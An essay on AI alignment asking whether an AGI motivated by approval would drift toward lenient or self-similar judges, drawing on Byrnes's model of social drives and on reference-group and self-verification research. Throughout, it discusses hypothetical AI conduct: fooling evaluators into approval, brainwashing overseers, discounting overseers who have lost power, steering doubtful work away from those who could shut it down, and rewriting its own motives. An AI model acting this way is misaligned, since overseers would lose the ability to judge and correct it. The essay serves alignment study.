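# Whether an approval-driven AGI would drift toward lenient or self-similar evaluators

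## Approval-driven AGI, reference groups and two kinds of drift

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hypothetical AI that could handle roughly the full range of tasks a human mind can. An approval-driven AGI would be motivated largely by wanting others to think well of it. The idea interests AI alignment researchers, who try to get AI systems to pursue the aims their designers intend, because a wish for approval seems to keep most humans fairly honest and considerate even when nobody is checking. Steven Byrnes, an AGI safety researcher trained as a physicist, has spent years studying how that wish works in people and whether programmers could build something like it into a machine. People care what friends, colleagues and heroes think of them and ignore much of what others think, and an AGI with a similar motive would also need some way to determine whose approval matters.

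In 2025, a commenter on Byrnes's essay *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* asked whose approval an AGI would value. People can see that birds have preferences about food, territory and mates, but they don't seek birds' approval because birds are outside their social world. Among humans, the commenter added, approval matters by degrees: people care a great deal about the approval of friends and idols, also care about that of nearby strangers, and care less about that of a distant group. An AGI might therefore treat humans as humans treat birds, or as an out-group whose opinions it notices but discounts. The commenter also asked whether it would value the opinions of other AGIs instead, and wanted designers to choose deliberately whose approval counts.

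The reply in the thread was that nobody can usefully discuss this without a concrete plan for building the AGI in question. Its programmers would have free parameters to set and places in the code to intervene, some of them unlike anything in a human or animal brain. One would first need to list these options, decide what to do with each, and then look for failures, including any that might appear when the AGI's circumstances change or when it modifies itself or builds a successor.

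That is fair, and the birds prove little by themselves. A bird has no opinion about anyone's lunch, whereas humans would have many opinions about an AGI and, for some time at least, could retrain it or switch it off. Still, somebody has to set the free parameters, and a designer who does not know how people come to trust one judge over another will struggle to tell which settings matter. Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, has since included a closely related worry in a list of ways such a design could fail. The list begins with the wrong "moral circle", in which the AGI's social drives leave out humans or include teddy bears.

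### Reinforcement learning, reward and brain-like AGI

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The system being trained, called the agent, observes its situation, acts, and receives a numerical reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The algorithm is usually designed to increase a discounted sum of rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ is a number slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less. Many designs have an actor, which proposes actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. A model-based agent also learns how the world responds to its actions and can test plans in that model before acting. Such an agent could predict that one reviewer will approve a piece of work and another will send it back.

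A reward function is code in an AI system that turns events into numbers, called rewards, which drive the system's learning. Byrnes argues that the brain has a reward function too, which makes pain bad and eating when hungry good, along with dozens of other things. Approval can enter a reward function from outside, when people rate what the agent does. For example, David Silver and Rich Sutton, two leading figures in reinforcement learning, have proposed that users report how satisfied they are, and that these reports tune a reward function that otherwise draws on signals from the environment. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes and criticises this proposal. Approval can also arise inside the agent, from its own beliefs about what others think, as in Byrnes's "Approval Reward", a proposed innate human drive that makes it rewarding when people who matter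 to us feel good about us. When approval comes from outside ratings, the evaluators are whoever gives the ratings, whereas with an inner drive they depend largely on whom the agent takes to matter.

Brain-like AGI is Byrnes's term for a hypothetical AI that gets its intelligence the way the human cortex and the brain areas connected to it do. Byrnes describes it as a model-based agent with an actor and a critic, broadly understood, and a slot in the source code where programmers can put any reward function. Byrnes considers the choice of reward function by far the most important point at which to intervene. The AGI would have Approval Reward only if somebody wrote it in, and Byrnes says nobody yet knows how to do that. A copy of the human drive might also fail to work as intended, since the AGI would not grow up in a human body, at human speed, in a human society.

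Large language models, by contrast, learn largely by imitating human writing. Byrnes grants that they already behave to some extent as if they had the drive, but declines to say whether that behaviour would survive in much stronger models, and does not expect language models to scale to AGI. The experimental evidence comes from language models, because researchers can run experiments on them now, but the theory of approval as a motive mostly concerns a different kind of machine.

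### Reference groups

Social psychologists asked whose opinion counts long before anyone asked it about machines. Herbert Hyman coined the term "reference group" in a 1942 monograph, *The Psychology of Status*, which studied how people judge their own standing. Hyman interviewed subjects about whom they compared themselves with, then ran experiments that changed the reference group to see how their self-appraisals changed. Hyman (1960), in *Reflections on Reference Groups*, recalled the monograph's central lesson that a researcher cannot decide in advance who the relevant others are and has to find out. More than half of the subjects had named particular individuals rather than any group.

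A reference group is a group whose standards or standing a person uses to judge themselves, whether or not they belong to it. Kuhn (1964), in *The Reference Group Reconsidered*, based the idea on psychological identification rather than formal membership. The classic illustration is Theodore Newcomb's 1943 study of students at Bennington, a liberal women's college. According to the encyclopedia article *Reference Groups*, many students from conservative homes grew more liberal as they came to identify more with the faculty and less with their families. This is a human case of evaluator drift, a gradual change in whose approval shapes someone's behaviour. The students did not obviously drift toward people who were easier to please, or toward people more like them than their own parents were.

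Robert Merton and Alice Kitt brought the concept of reference groups to sociologists in 1950. They said the theory should explain why people take the values or standards of others as a frame of reference, and what follows when they do. They drew on *The American Soldier*, a large study of US troops in the Second World War, in which soldiers' sense of deprivation depended less on how hard their lives were than on whom they compared themselves with.

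Two years later, Harold Kelley distinguished two functions of a reference group. One is to set standards (the "normative function"), and the other is to serve as a point of comparison against which people evaluate themselves and others. *The Use of the Semantic Differential in a Study of the Effects* (Evans, 1977), a dissertation on consumer behaviour, reports that Kelley linked the normative function to groups in which a person wants to "gain and maintain acceptance".

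The standard-setting kind matters more for an approval-driven AGI because it involves acceptance, which somebody has to grant or refuse. A comparison needs only some facts about the other person, so an amateur runner can compare times with an Olympic champion who will never hear of the runner. The two kinds mix in practice. One group can do both jobs, and a group's norms may even include rules about whom its members should not compare themselves with; a few of Hyman's interviewees in 1942 said that they made no comparisons at all, out of ideological distaste.

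Three tendencies from this tradition are relevant to an AGI's choice of judges. Similarity is the tendency to give more weight to people who seem like oneself. Leon Festinger proposed it in 1954 for comparisons of ability. Attainability is the tendency to favour standards and judges whose demands seem achievable. Self-enhancement is the motive to see oneself favourably, which can lead a person to favour flattering comparisons and judges.

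Much of the support for these tendencies comes from research on whom people compare themselves with. Hyman, who signed the main entry in the encyclopedia article, called the research on how people select their standard-setting groups "meager". Applying the comparison findings to whose approval people seek therefore requires a further argument, and the need for one is greater when applying them to machines.

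Some of the human evidence points the other way, so we cannot assume that drift always leads to more lenient or self-similar evaluators. Hyman liked a passage from 1890 in which the psychologist William James wrote that a person who defies the condemnation of family and club draws strength from the thought of better judges elsewhere. James called this kind of moral progress "the substitution of higher tribunals for lower". These judges are remote and hardly lenient. Hyman also points out that people seeking knowledge may defer to experts with whom they feel no kinship. When Kuhn surveyed the field in 1964, he still had to ask, "By what process do one's others get selected?" and whether the process had any regularities.

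### Leniency, self-similarity and how each could come about

An AGI's evaluators are all the people and AI systems whose approval or disapproval it receives, expects or imagines. Drift among them requires a starting point, so an AGI that never gave human opinion any weight, as in the comparison with birds, would have been badly designed from the start but would not have drifted. The harder case is an AGI that begins by caring what a broad range of people think and ends up caring what a narrower or different group thinks.

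An approval-driven AGI could drift toward lenient evaluators or toward self-similar ones. Lenient evaluators approve more of the same work than others do, because of low standards, credulity or fondness. Self-similar evaluators, such as other AI systems or copies of the AGI, resemble it in origin, abilities, interests or style. The two kinds of drift are easy to confuse because a copy may share the AGI's tastes and blind spots and so approve its mistakes. But a copy told to find fault can be a severe critic, and a tired human supervisor can approve anything that looks finished.

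The two kinds of drift also cause different harms. If an AGI comes to rely on easily pleased humans, people still judge its work, but the quality suffers. If it comes to rely on other AI systems, its work may stay excellent by their standards while human opinion loses influence over it. Telling the two apart takes a controlled comparison. An experimenter could offer the agent a human and an AI reviewer who approve the same share of its work, and see whether it still prefers one. The experimenter could then offer it two humans who differ only in strictness. An agent that prefers AI reviewers only because they are more lenient would presumably go back to humans if humans became the more lenient ones.

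Drawing on John French and Bertram Raven's work on social power, Hyman's entry notes that a group can use rewards and punishments to make members conform even if they don't identify with it. On Hyman's hypothesis, people therefore express the attitudes of the groups they belong to while holding those of their reference groups. Human overseers who control an AGI's training could likewise get compliance for a long time while the AGI took its standards from somewhere else, so its outward behaviour may be a poor guide to those standards.

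An agent could change who evaluates it by choosing its evaluators. It might send drafts to the reviewer who rarely objects, or put a request to whichever supervisor tends to grant such requests. It could also choose imagined evaluators. Hyman observed that people can think of many more groups than they ever meet, and Byrnes mentions people who act with an eye to how they would look to Jesus or a cartoon character. An AGI with an imagined audience could replace its members without any visible sign. How freely it can choose among real evaluators depends on the arrangements around it. Hyman thought that soldiers compared themselves with better-off soldiers, which made them less content, because the army made those groups so prominent. He also thought that people can probably choose flattering groups more freely where reality is less structured. By the same reasoning, overseers who fix in advance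 who reviews what leave an AGI little to choose from.

Training could produce a similar change even if the AGI never chooses its evaluators. Suppose that ten people rate an assistant's answers, seven of them credulous and three careful. On a hard question, a confident guess pleases the seven and an admission of ignorance pleases the three. The guess earns an average reward of 0.7 and the admission 0.3, so training makes guessing more likely. The assistant may be unable to tell the raters apart, but its behaviour increasingly suits the credulous ones. This shift comes from raters who approve of something easy to produce that others would reject. A rater who approves of everything doesn't contribute to it, because both answers get the same reward. If AI systems do some of the rating, training can favour whatever they happen to like in the same way. In a scheme like Silver and Sutton's, where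 satisfaction tunes the reward function, the pressure could affect the agent's rewards as well as its conduct.

Finally, an agent could keep its evaluators but change how they judge. Another commenter on the same essay by Byrnes wondered whether an AGI would find clever ways to fool people into approving. The commenter recalled an early experiment on learning from human ratings, in which a robot arm learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp it. The reply expressed "strong concerns" that Approval Reward would not work on an AGI, but offered no proof that it could not. Byrnes's 2026 notes describe an extreme case in which a superintelligence brainwashes humans into adoring fans, then alters their brains so that they can adore it more.

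This danger may well be worse than drift, but it differs from drift in that the evaluators stay the same and only their verdicts change. Either could cause approval to rise when the work has not improved. One way to tell them apart is to show evaluators some of the agent's old work again. If an evaluator now approves work they once rejected, their judgment has changed. If every evaluator still judges the old work as before, the agent may have moved toward those who were always easier to please.

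## How an approval reward gives some people's judgment more weight

People want approval from some people more than from others, and the people they prefer aren't always the ones who can help them most. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), Byrnes writes that he would be much happier to learn that Tom Hanks secretly thinks highly of him than that an obscure government bureaucrat does, even if the bureaucrat could do far more for his goals. He takes this as one sign that the desire for approval is innate, since a strategy learned for its benefits should favour the bureaucrat. It also means that whatever produces the desire must give each person's opinion a weight, and evaluator drift would be a change in those weights.

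Byrnes proposed a mechanism in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), but it is a hypothesis, and nobody has observed the circuit it describes. Byrnes is confident about some of the ingredients but calls the specific social drives built from them speculative and oversimplified at best. As far as Byrnes knows, neuroscientists have not yet identified the key groups of neurons, which are probably in the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain.

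### From someone's feeling to a reward

Suppose Alex has just shown some work to a colleague, Zoe. Everything Alex knows about Zoe, including what her frown means, is knowledge Alex's cortex learned after birth. The genome can build an innate drive, but it can't specify which brain cells will one day represent Zoe or her frown. Any theory of social drives has to explain how the learned knowledge connects to the innate drive.

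In Byrnes's account, innate detectors in Alex's brainstem respond to faces, voices and the way people move. They switch on a signal that roughly means Alex is thinking about a person. A learning process links this signal to whatever Alex's cortex is representing at the time, so that later just thinking of Zoe can switch it on too.

The signal then draws Alex's attention away from Alex's own bodily sensations for a fraction of a second. Concepts such as stress and delight normally track how Alex feels, but without that input they shift to match how Zoe seems to feel. If she looks delighted, the concept of delight becomes active, and the innate part of the brain receives a signal it normally receives when Alex is delighted. Byrnes calls this a "transient empathetic simulation". It is fast and involuntary, and it can contribute to spite as easily as to kindness.

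Two settings turn Zoe's apparent feeling into a reward for Alex. One places her on a scale from friend to enemy. Alex finds a friend's pleasure rewarding and a friend's displeasure unpleasant, and the reverse is true for an enemy. The other is a brief jump in bodily arousal when Alex notices and recognises her, which is larger when more seems to be at stake in dealing with her. Byrnes feels warmly toward both a neighbour and a boss, but reacts more strongly to the boss's feelings because those encounters matter more.

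This explains why Alex would want Zoe to be happy, but not why Alex would want her to think well of Alex. Byrnes argues that the same mechanism explains both. The detectors respond especially strongly when somebody makes eye contact, turns to face Alex or says hello, and at those moments the other person is nearly always thinking about Alex. The drive therefore comes to favour people feeling good while they think about Alex, which is Approval Reward. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes uses "Sympathy Reward" for cases where a friend's feelings have nothing to do with oneself.

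On this account, social instincts respond directly only to what others seem to feel, not to what they see or think. This matters for lenient evaluators because if Zoe is delighted with the work, the inferred feeling is the same whether she checked every line or none. Her carefulness can affect the reward only indirectly, by making her seem more important or more of a friend.

The evidence for all this is thin. Byrnes cites a 2014 experiment by Bartal and colleagues in which rats freed other rats from restraints only when they felt friendly toward them. That fits a friend-or-enemy setting, but Byrnes concedes that something simpler, such as a rewarding squeak, could explain it. When a commenter on *Social drives 1* suggested psychology experiments, Byrnes doubted that they could settle much. If people with stage fright looked more at the audience's eyes, Byrnes could say that eye contact causes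 the fright, and if they looked less, that frightened people look away. Because the theory could explain either result, neither would support it. Byrnes puts more hope in tracing the neurons.

### An idol and a flatterer

Byrnes gives the model in words and diagrams. A simplified version of it, for a single encounter, is

reward = friend setting × arousal × inferred feeling

Let the friend setting run from −1 (enemy) to 1 (friend), arousal from 0 to 1, and the inferred feeling from −1 (strong disapproval) to 1 (strong approval). Multiplying the three is cruder than what Byrnes has in mind. Very high arousal can be overwhelming and make an encounter unpleasant on its own. Byrnes also suspects that friend and enemy are two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, so switching from one to the other would change more than the sign.

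Suppose that Alex sees both an idol and a flatterer as friends, with a setting of 1. The idol is mildly pleased with Alex's work (0.3) and Alex's arousal is high (0.9), so the reward is 0.27. The flatterer is fully pleased (1.0), but Alex's arousal is low (0.2) because dealing with the flatterer feels unimportant, so the reward is 0.20. Alex therefore gets more reward from the stricter judge, who is less than a third as pleased.

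Small changes would reverse this. The flatterer's compliments become more rewarding than the idol's if Alex's arousal toward the flatterer rises above 0.27, or if the friend setting for the idol falls below about 0.74. Frequency also matters because reinforcement learning adds rewards up over time. Two compliments from the flatterer give a total reward of 0.40, which is more than one from the idol. Real idols are also sometimes disappointed. If this one is mildly pleased four times out of five and mildly displeased (−0.3) the fifth time, the average reward falls to 0.16, less than the 0.20 from each of the flatterer's compliments.

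But the flatterer, like a rater who approves of everything, praises every piece of work equally, so Alex mainly learns to spend time with the flatterer. The work suffers later, when time with the flatterer has replaced time in which the idol might have criticised it.

Whether the numbers are likely to move this way depends on what determines arousal. Byrnes once thought that people want someone's admiration in proportion to how much they admire that person, but he now thinks it depends on how high the stakes feel. A compliment from a boss can make someone's day even if they only mildly like the boss. Some causes of this feeling may be innate, such as a reaction to tall people, who could win a fight. Others are learned, above all whether someone can strongly affect one's life. Byrnes's nine-year-old son constantly tries to impress his parents and make them laugh, but he hardly cared about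 the admiration of a four-year-old who idolised him. This suggests that leniency alone does not attract people, since the four-year-old was easy to impress.

Flatterers can still get their judgment to count for more. Byrnes suggests that a person who is often present during good experiences, such as someone who brings food when one is hungry, may shift toward the friend end of the scale. Praise would presumably have the same effect. Liking someone can also raise the stakes, because they could then withdraw something one enjoys. And since people can fake feelings, anyone who learns what Alex responds to can steer Alex by showing delight or disappointment. Byrnes says he is hazy about how the brain updates the friend setting, so we can't use the model to predict how quickly any of this would happen.

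An AGI would at first have a lot at stake with human overseers who can retrain it or shut it down, so their opinions would matter greatly to it. If it came to depend on them less, a drive that worked like the human one could give their opinions less weight, even if it liked them as much as ever. The opinion of an overseer who became powerless would then count for little, like the four-year-old's.

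### Five ways for disapproval not to register

Byrnes lists five circumstances in which someone can react badly to Alex without Alex feeling the usual sting. Each changes a different part of the calculation.

1. Alex does not pay attention to the person, so the circuit never starts.
2. Alex pays attention, but without a gut sense of dealing with a person. Byrnes's examples for sympathy include seeing somebody as an automaton. An AGI that treated a reviewer's comments as error messages to clear might do something similar.
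3. Alex sees the person as an enemy, which reverses the sign. If the friend setting is −1 and arousal is 0.9, disapproval of −0.5 gives a reward of +0.45, and annoying the critic becomes enjoyable.
4. Alex sees the person as unimportant, so arousal is low and the disapproval hardly counts.
5. Alex believes that the person is pleased when they are not, which changes the inferred feeling.

These five things can happen by accident. But disapproval hurts, so the drive to please others also gives people a motive to bring one about. Byrnes thinks they do so largely through motivated reasoning, in which a thought becomes more likely because it feels better than the alternatives. Someone whose friends disapprove of their interests will find the subject unpleasant and stop raising it. Perhaps they fall out of touch with those friends and make new ones who think the interests are cool.

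That last case is a human example of evaluator drift, and nobody has to intend it. It is less clear that the drift leads to leniency. A teenager who joins a chess club to get away from friends who mock chess will find people who approve of the hobby but criticise opening moves harshly. The new friends are more like the teenager and may well be harder to impress. Byrnes's example shows people moving away from disapproval of something they care about, which will sometimes lead them to easier judges and sometimes to more demanding ones.

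Something must also restrain the motive to escape disapproval, or nobody would keep a critical friend. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes considers the same problem for sympathy, where the easiest way to stop feeling bad about a suffering friend is to look elsewhere. Byrnes is less surprised that people sometimes do this than that they don't always do it. Part of the proposed answer is that other people admire compassion, so it is pleasant to be someone who does not look away. Anxiety can also force attention onto an unpleasant subject, and humans have separate drives, including love, that keep them interested in one another. All three could plausibly help people listen to criticism too. An AGI whose programmers copied only the wish for approval would have the motive to escape disapproval but lack some of these restraints.

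### Flunkies

Powerful people tend to collect flunkies, which Byrnes attributes to two effects of Approval Reward. Powerful people can choose their company, and agreeable company feels nice. The people around them also have Approval Reward, which responds especially strongly to important people, so an honest adviser may slowly turn into a flunky. Byrnes claims to be unusually frank and independent-minded, but recalls feeling a strong urge to please and impress admired famous people when meeting them.

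The worked example suggests a puzzle, since an underling should be unimportant to the boss and flattery from unimportant people is worth little. The number of underlings may partly explain it, because ten flattering underlings at 0.20 each supply more reward than one respected critic at 0.27, and they are available all day. Also, the more powerful people become, the fewer others can affect their lives, so there may be nobody left whose approval carries a high weight.

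If an AGI becomes impressive and influential, it might seek out agreeable people while its reviewers, who have the human drive for approval, grow reluctant to disappoint it. That reluctance would make reviewers more lenient even if the same people stayed in the role, so rules that stop an AGI from picking its own reviewers would not prevent this.

Even Byrnes's own writing contains disagreement about how inevitable this is. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* includes a dialogue in which a pessimist says that people go off the rails when they have unchecked power over others. An optimist responds with the example of Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for three decades and, in the optimist's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. One contestable example cannot show that power is harmless, but whether a ruler ends up surrounded by flunkies may depend on the ruler's temperament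 as well as on the office.

### Imagined approval and pride

Much of the approval people get is imaginary. In Byrnes's model, a thought can trigger real reward, and *Social drives 1* uses the example of a spider to explain why this might have evolved. Innate circuits can detect a large spider in plain view, but not one that has crawled under the bed. If only a visible spider triggered a bad feeling, people could stop the feeling by closing their eyes, without getting away from the spider. So the brain learns which thoughts go with spiders, and those thoughts trigger the innate reaction. In the same way, imagining a friend's admiration gives a faint version of the reward for winning it.

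The echo is weak, but anyone can have it at any time. Byrnes suspects that many people think about how others see them thousands of times a day, often without noticing, and that the feeling they get is sometimes what we call pride. Byrnes feels an urge to reread a blog post after somebody important compliments it, and suspects that the pleasure comes from dimly imagining that person reading each paragraph and liking it.

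Imagined judges can make people behave better than real ones would. In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026), Byrnes describes an Alex who greatly admires Hugh, a lover of honesty. Alex could earn Hugh's real approval later by tricking Hugh into thinking that Alex is honest. But Alex has to think of the plan first, and imagines Hugh being appalled by it. This makes the plan feel bad, so Alex is less likely to carry it out, though other motives may still outweigh the feeling. An AGI that imagined a judge like this would have a reason not to deceive its overseers, even if it were certain to succeed.

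The protection depends on who the agent imagines and what it thinks they value. Byrnes notes that Alex's beliefs about Hugh matter, not what Hugh is actually like. This leaves open whether an agent could just imagine someone easier to please.

On the simplified formula, the agent would get more reward from imagining a delighted idol than from imagining a flatterer, because the idol has an arousal of 0.9 and the flatterer still has only 0.2. If an imagined reaction is worth a tenth of a real one, three thoughts of an ecstatic idol give a reward of 0.27, as much as the idol's mild approval in person, and the agent doesn't have to do any work for them. This is the fifth of Byrnes's escapes, but it takes place in the agent's imagination. An agent could keep the same heroes while imagining them as steadily kinder, and a list of whose approval it cared about would show no drift.

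People may do some of this without any motive to flatter themselves. Byrnes thinks that by default we assume others feel what we would feel in their place. He knows an eight-year-old who begs adults to watch him beat the boss of a video game. In a made-up but typical exchange, Byrnes watches, tells the boy plainly that it didn't interest him, and gets beaming thanks. The boy enjoys approval that Byrnes never gave. Byrnes now leans toward thinking that this mistake comes from a kind of cross-talk between thoughts rather than a false belief. If so, greater intelligence might not stop an AGI from making it, even though the mistake is obvious.

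In Byrnes's account, learned desires persist only if they keep predicting reward, so someone whose imagined triumphs keep ending in real embarrassment should eventually stop enjoying them. Byrnes also considers whether sympathy leads people to invent happy beings in order to share their joy, and can think of hardly any examples. If the temptation to invent admirers is equally weak, wholly invented lenient audiences should be rare. The pessimist in Byrnes's dialogue mentions people who write themselves into fan fiction so that a favourite character can compliment them, and the optimist replies that this is very uncommon.

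However, real life can correct an imagined judge only through real encounters. A commenter on the essay about Hugh objected that no feedback loop corrects imagined approval when it diverges from what is actually good. Byrnes replied that the essay was meant to understand something human brains can do, not to offer a plan for aligning an AGI. Some people do act on their self-image even when they expect those they love most to despise them for it. That independence is valuable if the judge they imagine has high standards, but it would also let a lenient one go uncorrected. An AGI's picture of its overseers could become more lenient if it worked for long stretches without human contact.

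### What designers could fix in advance

The designers of a brain-like AGI could write some of the weights it gives to people's judgment into its code, whereas parents have little say in whom their teenagers admire. Byrnes suggests two ways the designers could do this.

The easier one is to hold the friend setting permanently positive, so that the AGI never sees anybody as an enemy. It would take no pleasure in people's suffering or in provoking them, and so would lose the third way of escaping disapproval. Byrnes isn't worried that such an AGI would be unable to stand up to bullies, since sympathy for their victims is reason enough. But if the AGI understands others partly through its own emotions, as Byrnes thinks humans do, leaving out spite altogether could make it worse at recognising spite in others. It might need a small amount, perhaps only during training, unless programmers find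 another way to supply that knowledge.

The other is to choose whose approval counts. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes an AGI that watches a lot of YouTube and talks with live humans, who give it problems and tell it when they are pleased. Watching videos could teach it sympathy but not a wish for approval, because nobody in a video is thinking about the AGI. For the live conversations, Byrnes says programmers could pick which people the AGI admires using "straightforward video classifier solutions". A video classifier is a program that sorts footage into categories, here by who is on screen.

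Byrnes does not say how the classifier would connect to the reward. Most simply, it could set the arousal term, say to 1 when the AGI is dealing with a chosen person and to 0 otherwise. The AGI would then get no reward from the flatterer's enthusiasm, however often it sought it out. That would block the most direct way for someone to gain influence over the AGI through easy praise, and it would stop the AGI from deciding that its overseers had become unimportant.

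A face classifier doesn't check how carefully the chosen people judge, so if they are credulous or get tired, the AGI will have lenient evaluators by design. The classifier also wouldn't stop the AGI from misreading their reactions or imagining them as happier than they are. If the AGI learns to respond to the mere thought of a chosen person, as humans do, some of that response might spread to people and things that resemble them. The classifier could also make mistakes, and an AGI that wanted approval might have reason to look for them.

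Byrnes's more basic reservation is that choosing the judge does not determine how the AGI wins the judge's approval. Suppose programmers pick Hugh. Hugh will show approval in every case the AGI learns from, but only some of those cases will involve honesty. The AGI may therefore want to come across well to Hugh, and seeming honest is probably easier to learn than being honest. Byrnes would rather start with something the AGI likes for its own sake, such as resolving confusion, and hope that this grows into pride in being truthful. Approval from real people would still matter, partly because the AGI should share what it finds out with them.

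Designers would also have to decide whether the AGI's gut reactions should keep changing after training. If they keep changing in response to new feedback, the AGI may eventually find situations in which the feedback no longer matches what the designers meant. If they stop changing, they may no longer make sense as the world and the AGI's understanding of it change. Byrnes finds both options uncomfortable but tentatively prefers to let the learning continue, as it does in humans. That choice would leave room for drift in whose judgment the AGI values, even if the designers had picked the first evaluators carefully.

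Finally, the AGI might undo the design by rewriting its own code or building a successor with different motives. Byrnes acknowledges this in a footnote, but thinks the plans under discussion would be "reflectively stable" if they worked at all, meaning that an AGI with these motives would choose to keep them. Byrnes also admits to not having thought about this very carefully. The view has some logic, because an agent uses its current motives to evaluate a plan to change them. An AGI that cares what Hugh thinks would consider his opinion of a plan to stop caring, and Hugh would presumably object.

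That argument covers changes that the AGI considers as plans, but the person who drifts away from disapproving friends never considers a plan to replace them. The pessimist in Byrnes's dialogue similarly worries that values might shift gradually without anyone intending it, as human cultures do. The optimist replies that cultures drift because nobody is in charge of them, whereas a single AGI with foresight could notice a pattern in its own behaviour and disapprove of it. The AGI would be more likely to notice the pattern if it still listened to someone with a reason to point it out.

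## Self-enhancement: choosing evaluators who think well of us

People can't choose everyone who judges them, but they often choose whom to ask for advice and whom to work with next. If self-enhancement guides those choices, a person's circle could slowly fill with admirers without anyone in it becoming less strict. Whether people choose this way depends on what they already think of themselves and on what they lose by dropping a critic. An approval-driven AGI that could pick its own evaluators might likewise drift toward those who think well of it.

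### Colleagues who criticise

Green, Gino and Staats, in *Shopping for Confirmation*, studied about 250 employees of a food-processing company in the western United States. The employees rated themselves and their peers every December from 2012 to 2014, and named the colleagues in their network every January from 2012 to 2015. The study called feedback "disconfirming" if it was more negative than the employee's own assessment. Employees were more likely to drop a colleague from their network in the year after receiving such feedback. When it came from a colleague they couldn't drop because of their job, they instead sought out new people with few ties to their usual circle. Those who did this performed worse over the following year.

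Bad working relationships could explain some of this, because two people who don't get on may rate each other harshly and then stop working together. In a laboratory study, the researchers set the ratings themselves. They asked 305 students to write a short story and rate its creativity from 1 to 10. Each student then received a partner's review that scored the story two points above or below the student's own rating. Of the students given the higher score, 70.1% wanted to work with the partner again, compared with 56.2% of those given the lower score. The poster reporting the study describes this choice both as joining the partner for a trivia game and as seeking the partner's advice. Students found the low scores more threatening, and this accounted for nearly all of the difference.

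A score two points too high is flattery more than confirmation, so the students may have been drawn to a flatterer or put off by a critic. The researchers report the same result in another experiment where the confirming partner gave exactly the student's own score, which suggests that criticism alone was enough to put them off. They also report that students who first had a chance to affirm their own worth did not find the criticism threatening and kept the partner. Even in the original experiment, more than half of the criticised students chose to work with their critic.

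There is a serious reason not to rely on these numbers. After an 18-month investigation, Harvard Business School determined that Francesca Gino had committed academic misconduct, The Harvard Crimson reported. The allegations involve other papers, published in 2012, 2014, 2015 and 2020. Simmons (2024) argued in *Harvard's Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered* that comparing the 2020 paper's original and published data shows how someone changed them to produce the result. Simmons is one of the bloggers who alerted Harvard, and Gino sued both the bloggers and the university.

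Gino denies the allegations. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025, and on 2 November 2026 a federal judge ruled for Harvard on all eight of her claims. The judge stressed that the ruling did not determine whether she had committed misconduct (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial*). Gino has since asked the judge to reconsider one claim, and Harvard's defamation counterclaim is still pending (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*). None of this shows a problem with the feedback study, but no conclusion should depend on that study alone.

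*Practical support aids addiction recovery* reports that participants with a clear sense of themselves in a healthy role, such as looking after others, fired sponsors who could not reflect a positive image of them. These participants may have wanted praise, or they may have wanted sponsors who saw them as they saw themselves. Both motives lead to the same choice for people who think well of themselves.

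### When people prefer an unfavourable judge

William Swann, a social psychologist, proposed that people want others to confirm whatever they firmly believe about themselves, a motive he calls self-verification. People who think well of themselves should choose a favourable judge whether they want praise or confirmation, so researchers need people who think badly of themselves to separate the two motives. These people should choose a favourable judge if they want praise, but not if they want confirmation.

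In a 1992 experiment, Swann and colleagues let people choose between an evaluator who had a good impression of them and one who had a bad impression. People with positive self-views preferred the favourable evaluator, while people with negative self-views preferred the unfavourable one. In *The Trouble with Change* (1997), Swann counts more than a dozen replications in different laboratories. People made this choice even when they could have left for a different experiment, so they weren't just avoiding the more awkward conversation.

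People with negative self-views who chose a critical evaluator didn't enjoy the criticism. One participant with low self-esteem liked the favourable evaluation but doubted that it was correct, and chose the critic, who "seems to know more about me". Swann thinks that such people are drawn to praise at first, and only then compare it with what they believe about themselves. When the researchers rushed the decision, or had people rehearse a phone number while making it, those with negative self-views were less inclined to choose the critic. When they then had time to think, they switched to the critic.

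In Byrnes's account, Approval Reward responds quickly and involuntarily to how someone seems to feel, which resembles the immediate attraction to praise. It doesn't include the slower check of praise against what one believes about oneself. An AGI with this drive would make that check only if it also wanted an accurate picture of itself, or found one useful.

Kwang and Swann (2010), in *Do People Embrace Praise Even When They Feel Unworthy?*, combined the results of many studies to see which motive was stronger. They found that both were real and neither dominated. According to Seih's (2013) summary, people felt better after praise even if they had negative self-views, but their judgments about the feedback, such as its accuracy, followed their self-views. Swann had a stake in the outcome because self-verification theory was his, and the two researchers excluded some studies that they thought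 tested it unfairly. Still, the split between feelings and judgments helps explain the participant who liked one evaluator and chose the other.

Self-verification also limits how much flattery people welcome. In a study of married couples, people with positive self-views were less intimate with spouses who judged them either negatively or extremely positively. They seem to have wanted their spouse's opinion of them to be about as good as their own. Kwang and Swann suggest that a practical reason to avoid someone who thinks too highly of you is that they may eventually be disappointed and leave.

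When rejection is likely, people seem to give up on self-verification and prefer kinder judges. In secure relationships, such as many marriages, they are more willing to hear an unflattering truth. Swann describes a similar effect in therapy, where Stephen Finn and Mary Tonsager formed warm relationships with patients before giving them feedback that matched their self-views, some of it harsh. Two weeks later, these patients had higher self-esteem than patients who received no feedback.

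This complicates the earlier suggestion that an AGI would care most about overseers who could shut it down. It might care a great deal about their opinion, but if it feared rejection as people do, it would also have more reason to send its doubtful work to someone else. Overseers could reduce this pressure by deciding separately whether the work is good and whether to keep the AGI running. An AGI that did not mind being replaced wouldn't feel this pressure.

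An AGI might also be very capable and know it. Self-enhancement and self-verification both lead people with a high opinion of themselves toward favourable judges, so Swann's findings give little reason to expect such an AGI to seek out critics. They suggest only that it might reject praise that exceeded its opinion of itself.

### Why a confident person doubts a critic

People can also come to ignore their critics without wanting praise. Markant (2025), in *Self-verification and the perceived reliability of uncertain feedback sources*, explains this with a simple model. A person receiving feedback is unsure whether they have some trait and whether the source is reliable. A reliable source always tells the truth, and an unreliable one answers at random. The person updates both beliefs using Bayes' rule, which gives more weight to whichever explanation makes the feedback more likely.

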